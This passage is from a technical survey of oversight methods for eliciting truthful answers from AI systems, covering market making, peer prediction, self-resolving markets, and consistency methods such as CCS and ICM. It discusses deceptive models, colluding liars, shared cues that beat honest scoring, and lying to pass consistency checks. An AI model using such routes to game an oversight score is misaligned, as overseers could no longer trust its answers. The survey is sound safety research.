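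Shah also argued that market making is weaker than debate in complexity-theoretic terms. A debate judge only has to recognise the better of two arguments, but a market-making judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented. He compared debate to PSPACE and market making to NP, where the whole proof must be short enough for the judge to check. Debaters who disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers can settle it in ten rounds by halving the disputed part of the list each time. A market-making judge who can add only two numbers at a time has no reason to trust a claim about the sum of half the list, so the adversary would have to present all 1,023 additions.

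Hubinger's answer was to let arguments cite M's predictions on other questions. The judge accepts only two kinds of argument about a list:

- The total of a single number is that number.
- The total of a longer list is *z*, because M predicts *x* for the first half and *y* for the second, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7, and M predicts 8 for the first pair, 9 for the second and 18 for the whole list. The adversary can point out that 8 + 9 is 17 and earn a reward for moving M's prediction. If M is wrong about a pair, the adversary can correct that prediction using the single numbers. The adversary has nothing to correct only when M's predictions are right for every part of the list. An optimal M therefore gives the right total at once, and the judge never has to do more than one addition, however long the list is.

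In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger extends this to any computer program. The judge checks one step of the program and relies on M's prediction for the rest. If arguments may contain pointers to texts too long for the judge to read, market making can answer every question that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually. Without pointers, it can still solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. The judge asks about the program's state at a numbered step, and the number is short enough to read even for very late steps, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits.

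Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), applies the same technique to amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model learns to imitate the person's answers. Amplification has no adversary and no market, so the extra power seems to come from letting the judge rely on a model's other answers, with the payoff needed only to make those answers correct.

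The proofs assume that it does. They take M to be optimal and the judge to ignore every argument that doesn't have the prescribed form. But during training, many of M's predictions will be wrong. Shah pointed out that the adversary can cite a wrong prediction, and the judge will then give feedback as though that prediction were right.

Another commenter added that errors accumulate. M's total for 1,024 numbers depends on its predictions for 2,046 shorter lists and single numbers. If each of these has an independent 0.1% chance of introducing an error, M's total has about a 13% chance of being right. The argument is unstable in the sense used for prover-estimator debate, since one wrong subclaim can make the conclusion wrong. Hubinger replied that his result concerns the limit of unlimited training data.

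A commenter on the complexity post objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so no real M could be optimal on the problems that make these results impressive. Shah answered that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, and that complexity classes were only an analogy for what people can do.

### Circular arguments

Citing M's predictions also makes circular arguments possible. In Shah's example, M predicts that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8. The adversary can support each equation with the other. If the numbers were so long that the judge could check only the algebra connecting the equations, the judge would accept both.

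Adding up a list avoids this because each argument refers to a shorter list, until the list is a single number that the judge can read. Other questions may have no such order. For example, a judge might trust an AI system's test results because the system seems honest, and think it is honest because of those results.

Hubinger believes that, for anything a computer could work out, the judge could in principle insist on arguments that lead to simpler questions. Shah didn't expect people to manage this in practice. But he thought there might be so many ways to argue for the truth that they would almost never all fail in the same way. He said he would like to see experiments. He considered debate less vulnerable, because the transcript shows the whole line of argument and the opponent can point out any circular reasoning short enough to fit in it.

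### A settled prediction may not be a settled opinion

The scheme also assumes that the judge's opinion will eventually settle. Shah observed that it won't if, whatever answer the judge holds, the adversary can say something to change it.

M's prediction can look stable even then. Suppose one argument leads the judge to 0.9, another leads her to 0.2, and she believes whichever she heard last. The adversary picks between them at random for a fixed number of rounds. Until the last round, M's best prediction of her final opinion is the average, 0.55, and neither argument changes it. Meanwhile, the judge keeps changing her mind and never holds the opinion M predicts.

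Hubinger replied to Shah that misleading arguments lose their value if other arguments can undo their effect. In one of Shah's examples, the adversary's argument is that a random sample of two numbers from a list of 100 gave 20 and 30, so the total is an estimated 2,500. In fact the adversary chose two of the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. If a later argument would persuade the judge to disregard the sample, a well-trained M will account for this, so the false claim won't change its prediction. Shah said this works only if all the necessary corrections fit into the transcript.

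The judge's opinion can also settle on something false. Hubinger accepted that some false arguments may convince the judge more than any true ones, even after she has heard every counterargument. He thought market making would probably still reach better conclusions than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, but he didn't hold this view strongly. Market making appealed to him mainly because it needs only step-by-step myopia.

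One commenter described an adversary whose first argument persuades the judge to adopt an extreme opinion and read no further. The adversary earns a large reward, and M's predictions are stable and accurate from then on because the judge ignores all later arguments.

M might also influence the opinion it is predicting. If the judge trusts M's predictions when arguments cite them, M can lower its loss by making predictions that come true because it made them. Hubinger therefore requires M to be myopic too, so that it predicts without regard to the effects of its predictions.

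Some opinions would take too long to settle. A commenter gave the example of an educated person in 1690 considering "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" and asked what M would do with a question that hard. If training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what the judge thinks at that point, which may depend mostly on what she already believed. Stopping only when M's prediction has converged avoids this, but the developer then has to discard questions that take too long, so M isn't trained on them.

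Hubinger preferred to wait for convergence. He didn't know how M would handle questions that took longer to converge than any in its training. He also suspected that most training setups of this sort would produce a deceptive model, or at least one that wasn't what the designers intended.

### An experiment with prompted models

In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small working version of the scheme with publicly available language models. The models could perform their roles, but Holmes had not yet implemented the training steps and did not evaluate whether the method worked.

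The first larger test came from Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*. They used 16 models from three families and five sets of questions with two possible answers:

- TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions
- CommonsenseQA 2.0, which tests general knowledge and reasoning
- Scruples, which presents everyday moral dilemmas from online forums
- the Justice and Commonsense parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement

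In each run, a model acting as market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The same model, acting as trader, then wrote a one-sentence argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker revised its judgement, and the exchange continued until the market maker's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another or it had made ten judgements. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the first and last judgements. The table shows each model's average change in accuracy across the five sets, in percentage points, along with its best and worst results.

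| Model | Average change | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.7 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 5.9 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −1.2 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.5 | 19.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0 | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
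| Qwen3 32B | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5 | 13.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 1B | −0.2 | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 3B | 2.1 | 9.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.4 | 1.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.9 | 17.0 | −1.6 |

Most of the benefit went to the Qwen models, which gained 7.0 points on average and improved in 33 of 35 comparisons. The other nine models gained 1.3 points on average and got worse in 20 of 45. On the Justice questions, both the GPT and the Llama families lost accuracy on average. (The paper gives the GPT loss as 1.00 point, but its five results average a loss of 0.31. The larger figure leaves out GPT-4.1 nano, the only one of the five that improved.)

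Gho and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this, with a peak at 8B, but the largest Qwen model gained more than the next largest. Among the GPT-4.1 models, the smallest gained most, and the Llama results show no clear pattern. The published gains have no margins of error, so changes of a point or two may be due to chance.

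The paper also reports accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, though debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own starting point.

The market may have contributed little even to the large gains. The experiment measured them against the model's first answer, so it can't separate the effect of the trader's arguments from the effect of reconsidering. A fairer baseline would have been the model's answer after reconsidering just as many times without a trader. Because one model played both roles, the trader also probably shared the market maker's misconceptions.

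The stopping rule was also loose. It would count successive probabilities of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 as settled, even though the model had just switched from no to yes and its next judgement might be even higher.

The experiment also left out the payoffs. Gho and colleagues say the trader had an incentive to change the prediction as much as possible, but they only instructed it to do so. The trader was not rewarded for moving the probability, the market maker was not penalized for being wrong, and no training took place. The sample prompt also told the trader not to make up information. Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore how the method performs under deception, which Hubinger's payoffs are supposed to make unprofitable.

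The experiment also had no separate judge. Hubinger's M predicts someone else's final opinion, but the market maker here gave its own, which the researchers checked against an answer key. The results therefore can't show whether a model can learn to predict where a judge's opinion will settle, or whether that opinion would be correct.

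## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other answers

Peer prediction pays each participant according to what other participants answered. It has no judge, whereas market making needs one whose opinion eventually settles. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* that the obvious payment rule, paying for agreement, can reward lying.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers of a good product have a good experience 85% of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the first buyer is paid only for matching the next review, she will report a good experience.

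Miller and colleagues instead have a central system turn her review into a forecast of the next one, and pay her the logarithmic score of that forecast. The system forecasts a 54% chance that the next review will be good if she reports a bad experience, and 71% if she reports a good one. After a bad experience, she also believes the chance is 54%, so an honest report produces the forecast she agrees with. Her expected score is then −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and she doesn't have to calculate anything.

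The advantage of honesty is only 0.06 points. At \$100 a point, that would outweigh an outside benefit from lying of up to about \$6, which she might have if the seller is her friend. Miller and colleagues suggest scaling up the payments to overcome such conflicts of interest, or to cover the cost of testing the product properly. But this requires a rough estimate of the outside benefit, which a developer may not have for an AI model with aims of its own.

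The system also has to know how common good products are and how often each kind satisfies its buyers. Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", also from 2004, removes this requirement by asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If people predict that 20% will give an answer and 30% do, that answer earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. People tend to take their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so each expects the honest answer to score best. The designer doesn't need to know the participants' prior beliefs, but the participants must all have the same ones.

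Peer prediction needs some condition on prior beliefs, as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) explains. Two reviewers with different priors may end up with the same expectations about the next review, even though one found a fault and the other didn't. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both, so both have an incentive to report the same thing, and one of them would be lying.

People may not respond to these payments as intended. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, in which participants told the truth more often when they received a fixed fee than when they received peer prediction payments. The task took little effort, though, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

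### A score for written answers

Qiu and colleagues adapt the idea to language models. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. An expert, which may be a much weaker model, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it. The source earns:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

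The participants take turns in both roles. Targets earn nothing, but participants don't know which role they are playing when they answer.

Suppose the true answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and two reporters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (64% of the time) or both are wrong (4%), so 68% of the time in all. Without the source's answer, the expert gives each possible target answer a probability of 0.5. With it, the expert gives 0.68 to the same answer and 0.32 to the other. The source therefore earns ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 for a match and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 for a mismatch. On average:

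| What the reporters do | Source's average score |
|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.066 |
| The source lies, the target is honest | −0.205 |
| Both lie | 0.066 |
| Both always answer yes | 0 |
| Both copy an irrelevant cue | 0.693 |

The score also rewards effort. A source that guesses while the target does the work matches the target's answer half the time and earns −0.069 points on average. Doing the work raises the source's average score by about 0.136 points, so if the work costs \$1 of computation, a point has to be worth at least \$7.40 for the source to gain by doing it.

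Two reporters who both reverse their answers match as often as two honest reporters, so they get the same score. Qiu and colleagues adapted their mechanism from *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023), which proves that honest reporting scores higher than any other equilibrium except those that relabel the answers in this way. A few questions with known answers would expose the reversal.

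If both always answer yes, the expert can predict the target without the source's help, so the source gets no reward. Rewarding agreement would give these uninformative answers the highest possible score. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls such equilibria a long-standing concern and builds on a scheme that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013. In its simplest form, a reporter gains a point for matching a peer on the same question and loses one for matching the peer's answer to a different question. Honest reporters in the example would average 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 points, and constant reporters would average 1 − 1 = 0.

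### When copying pays more than honesty

In the last row of the table, which is more worrying, both reporters ignore the content of the question and answer yes whenever the question has an even number of characters. The expert has learned from past questions that their answers always match, but it can't count characters. It therefore gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5 without the source's answer and 1 with it. The source earns ln 2, or about 0.693, which is more than ten times what it earns for answering honestly.

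Reporters who follow the cue always match, so they score 0.307 even if the expert hasn't noticed the pattern and still expects honest reporters. The multi-question scheme has the same weakness and would give them 0.5 instead of 0.18. The cue becomes worthless only if the expert can read it too, because the expert can then predict the target without the source.

The theorem of Qiu and colleagues that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. Reversing that answer or adding noise to it can't make it more informative about the other answers. The character count is an outside signal, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Treating the count as part of each participant's private information wouldn't help much, since the theorem would then favour reporting the count along with the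 answer.

Miller and colleagues recognised a related problem: an economist on a review panel may have a sense of what the computer scientists will think, and may be tempted to report that instead of her own view. They compare this to an economic model of "yes-men", employees who say what they think the boss will say, and note that no scoring function can recover just the employee's own opinion. They suggest asking for the other information separately, for example by having each reviewer also rate a proposal from the other discipline's perspective. A developer can ask for it separately only after identifying the cue.

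Language models could share cues without conspiring. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the score covers the participant's entire written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning counts for much more than the final answer. If two copies of a model tend to approach a problem in the same way, each one's reasoning may help the expert predict the other's wording, even when both are wrong. (A later section covers how often models share errors.) Using a weak expert makes this worse because it misses more of the patterns that the participants can follow.

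### How many participants the theory needs

The second theorem of Qiu and colleagues replaces the common prior with many participants and experts whose priors are independent draws from one population. It also limits how far those priors can differ, and shows only that honesty is approximately an equilibrium. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by lying alone. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least:

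(16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ)

Here |*A*| is the number of possible answers. *I*₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and *L*₀ limits how far two priors can differ, both on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose *I*₀ and *L*₀ are both 1, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 2.7. For a question with four possible answers, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. A limit of 0.1 is loose, since honesty earned only 0.066 in the yes-or-no example. If the answers are free text of up to about 1,000 characters (one of the paper's examples), the formula gives about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups, such as the four participants and one expert in the training experiment, may still work, because the group sizes in the theorem are sufficient but not necessary.

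Both theorems concern average scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional mechanisms make guarantees only about averages, and they look for a stronger property. The difference matters here because Qiu and colleagues use the scores only to pick out the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then train the model to prefer the highest-scoring ones. A strategy whose scores are lower on average but more variable could get the highest score more often than honesty does.

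### What happened with real models

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the ratings of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

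This is an impressive result for such a small expert, but the conditions were favourable. The scored answers came from four copies of the Llama model, only one of which was told to lie, so the honest copies were in the majority. The researchers also collected the pairs before training, so the model could not search for new answers that would exploit the expert.

Peer prediction also detected deception. Models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues found that it generally resisted deception better as the size gap widened. They explain that a capable expert can largely work out the answer by itself, while a weak one relies on the source, so the source's honesty affects the weak expert's predictions more.

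They also measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct. The participants ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness:

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
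| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, the correlation between score and correctness was negative, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even when the score is good. That is true, but it doesn't explain a negative correlation. The explanation about capable experts doesn't either, since it predicts only that the source's answer will matter less.

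They recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and using the best one. This is sensible, but it assumes that the expert that works best on questions people can check will also work on questions they can't.

Factors other than size also matter. In another test, Qiu and colleagues paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. Averaged over six participant models, the figure was 74% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen expert, 73% with a 0.5-billion-parameter one and only 58% with a 3-billion-parameter one. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, it was 62%.

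The theory doesn't explain how the expert could tell two participants apart. The score stays the same if source and target swap places, because it equals log P(both answers) − log P(source's answer) − log P(target's answer). An expert with consistent probabilities would therefore give the honest model and the liar equal scores for predicting each other. The difference probably came from inconsistencies in the experts' probability estimates, which other experts may not share.

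Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 0.33 in other subjects. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific subjects. If so, the method works worst on the contested questions for which developers most need an alternative to human judgement.

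### When most participants lie

Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of liars among four copies of the Llama model. With a Mistral expert of 7 billion parameters, the honest copies scored higher when there was one liar, but the liars scored higher when there were two or three. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when there were two liars, and the results were mixed when there were three. The researchers also tested whether a single participant would have scored higher by switching from lying to honesty. With the small expert, on the whole it would have, however many of the others lied.

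Qiu and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether peer prediction simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's. One used participants from different model families, and the other used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Weak experts continued to do better in both. The same was true with a model from Wen and colleagues' experiments that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF rather than from an instruction to lie.

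These tests make the objection less plausible but don't rule it out. Three honest models will often give the same correct answer, while three liars can each invent a different falsehood, so honest answers may resemble one another more even when there are as many liars as honest models. A stricter test would have all the liars defend the same falsehood.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only a participant that lies alone, and that guarantees against collusion are an unsolved problem. They hope for a guarantee similar to Byzantine fault tolerance, which lets a computer network keep working when a limited share of its parts send false messages. Such a guarantee would still require a limit on how many participants lie, and copies of a single model may all start lying at once.

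### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction can also settle a prediction market on a question whose answer nobody will ever observe. The simplest approach, paying traders according to the market's own final price, would leave them nothing to forecast except one another. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The prices correctly predicted 75% of the replications, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so this accuracy is no evidence for settling markets at their own final prices.

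Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last *k* participants receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns a payment for moving the forecast closer to the final one.

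If a participant moves the forecast from *p* to *q* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). This is Hanson's rule, except that a contract pays the final probability instead of \$1 or nothing. If the final forecast is 0.9, each "yes" contract pays 90 cents.

Participants may try to manipulate the final forecast. In one of the paper's examples, the first participant's private information leads her to estimate a probability of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second and last participant knows almost nothing. If the first participant's true estimate is 0.49 and she reports it, her logarithmic score against the final forecast is −0.69. Reporting 0.99 instead raises her score to −0.055, because the second participant believes her and reports nearly the same probability.

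The flat fee is meant to prevent this by ensuring that at least *k* more people forecast between her and the person who settles her payment, so that their independent information outweighs her lie. If everyone's information is right 80% of the time, *k* = 6 is enough to make honesty strictly best, according to the paper's formula. If accuracy ranges from 55% to 80%, the formula gives about 1,000 because it allows for the case where all the later participants are poorly informed, though a smaller *k* may be enough.

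The closing time has to be random because participants who knew they were among the last would have no reason to be accurate. Miller and colleagues warned that in a fixed sequence, honesty could break down at the end and then for each earlier participant in turn. With *k* = 6 and a 1 in 26 chance of closing after each forecast, a participant has about a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee, but can't tell in advance whether they will.

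Honesty is again only one of several equilibria. If everyone reports the same number, the first participant is paid for moving the forecast there and the rest earn nothing. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.99 would earn the first participant 0.64. Srinivasan and colleagues also considered scoring each forecast against the one a fixed number of steps later, so that participants wouldn't have to wait for the market to close. Participants could then earn unlimited payments by alternating between forecasts of 0 and 1, which is one reason to score everyone against a single final forecast.

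The proof assumes rational participants who care only about their expected payment, share a common prior and have information that is independent given the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions to guarantee honest trading. But if independence fails, the consequences are worse in a self-settling market, because the final forecaster may share the participants' error, and they are then paid for agreeing on it. In an ordinary market, traders who share an error lose money once the outcome is known.

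Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their design when they wrote the paper, and they call experiments the most important next step. They want to try it on questions with and without known outcomes, but only the first kind can show whether the final forecasts are accurate.

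## Consistency: scoring a model's answers against each other

In a self-resolving market, each payment depends on what other participants know. Consistency methods instead use a single model and compare its answers across related questions. Developers can use them to check answers for contradictions, to find the set of labels that fits together best, or to train a model until its answers agree.

If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but answers that agree may still all be wrong. Searching for coherent labels and training for consistency both rely on agreement, so anyone using these methods needs a further reason to expect that consistent answers are more likely to be true.

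### Betting against contradictions

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and also gives its negation 0.6. A bettor can then sell the forecaster a \$1 contract on each for a total of \$1.20. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the bettor keeps 20 cents whatever happens. A forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't offer a guaranteed profit, even if the claim is false.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions in a model's answers when nobody can say what the right answer is. The paper found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records getting worse at some points, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record. These systems are old, so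 the examples don't show how often current models contradict themselves, but the logic of the checks hasn't changed.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how bad a contradiction is. It treats a model's probabilities as prices quoted by Hanson's market maker, with *b* set to \$1, and calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Against 0.6 and 0.6, the bettor does best to push both prices down to 0.5, which earns ln(0.25/0.24), or about 4 cents, whether or not the claim is true. (The profit is below 20 cents because the bettor sells less than half a contract on each side before the prices reach 0.5.)

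A pair of answers fails the check if a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 from it, so 0.55 and 0.55 only just fail. The measure is stricter near certainty. Answers of 0.99 and 0.11 also add up to 1.10, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large.

A developer could use this profit as a penalty in training. But a model could avoid the penalty by giving 0.5 to every claim and its negation, or by lying and adjusting its related answers to match. Asking more related questions makes a lie harder to maintain, but not impossible.

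### Looking for truth in the activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied consistency to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
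2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This is meant to remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Fit a probe, a simple function that converts the activations into a probability that the text is true.

If the probe gives *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for that question is:

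(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. Answering 0.5 to both gives 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.01. Reversing them to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better labelling, although they also describe a way to tell the two apart without an answer key.

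The assumption about motives matters less here than in debate or peer prediction, because the loss trains only the probe and the model receives no reward. Burns and colleagues instead assume that few features other than truth have this consistent structure.

Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The researchers also tested putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

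*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) shows that the assumption about other features is false, because countless properties besides truth also fit. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of characters, a probe that outputs 1 and 0 when the property holds, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero.

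The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a less artificial test, the prompt stated Alice's opinion of each review and described her as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned to identify her opinion.

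CCS's predictions were also similar to those of a standard statistical method that has no consistency loss and only finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests that CCS succeeds when truth happens to be the most prominent difference between the texts.

### Finding labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for coherence in the labels a model gives to examples. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels *D* with the highest score:

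U(*D*) = α Σ ln P(label *i* | example *i* and all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest. Simple rules define the contradictions. For instance, two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true.

An example in the ICM paper has four claims. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second says the reverse. The third says that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. Labelling them false, true, false and true avoids contradiction and fits a single idea of harmlessness. Reversing all four labels also avoids contradiction, but the model gives the reversed labels a lower probability because it has already learned something about what "harmless" means. ICM can therefore distinguish the two labellings, which the CCS loss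 cannot do.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent alternatives and choose the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger falls and later in the search.
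5. Repeat from step 2, which may also revise earlier labels.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on the labels, or shows them to it as examples.

Logical consistency has little weight in the score. Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with α = 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a contradiction lowers the score only as much as a fall of 0.04 in the sum of log-probabilities. Maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so step 3 repairs them directly. The consistency rules are mainly useful for preventing the model from giving every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable but useless to the developer. Without the rules, the model almost always did this on one task but rarely on another.

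The table shows the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels, alongside CCS probes and models fine-tuned on labels from outside.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

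The outside labels come from an answer key for the first two tasks and from human ratings for Alpaca. ICM also scored 80% at judging which of two blog posts a man had written, while people scored 60%. This is good evidence that the method can bring out abilities that human labels would miss.

The researchers then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. However, the scores came from another reward model, so they measure predicted approval.

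When Wen, Ankner and colleagues put labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, ICM's labels also gave higher accuracy than labels with the same number of random errors. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors are probably the model's own misconceptions, and fine-tuning on these labels may entrench them.

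To show where the method fails, the researchers built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't represent mentioning the sun as part of what makes a poem good. Both ICM and CCS therefore assume that what the developer wants, usually truth, is the most salient coherent feature the model represents. A feature is salient if it stands out in how the model distinguishes the examples.

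### When something else is more salient than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks make this assumption look safer than it is. In these benchmarks, truth is often the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties and tested several methods on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

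They replaced the full ICM search with a procedure that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. Earlier work had found this procedure about as accurate as the full search. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from an easy task with known answers, in this case judging which of two numbers is larger.

The model had to choose which of two maths solutions was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a professor favoured a randomly chosen solution. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation in one of the solutions, and by less than 2 with a change of tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it was more salient to the model.

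Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked which statements were left-wing, but nearly every method still sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked which were factually correct.

**Unbalanced data.** A developer looking for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. This could be a problem for CCS, which removes the effect of the wording by subtracting the "Yes" average from the "Yes" texts and the "No" average from the "No" texts. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false.

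CCS did get much worse when all the maths solutions in its training data were correct. By the same reasoning, it should also have got worse when all of them were wrong, but it did at least as well as it did with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

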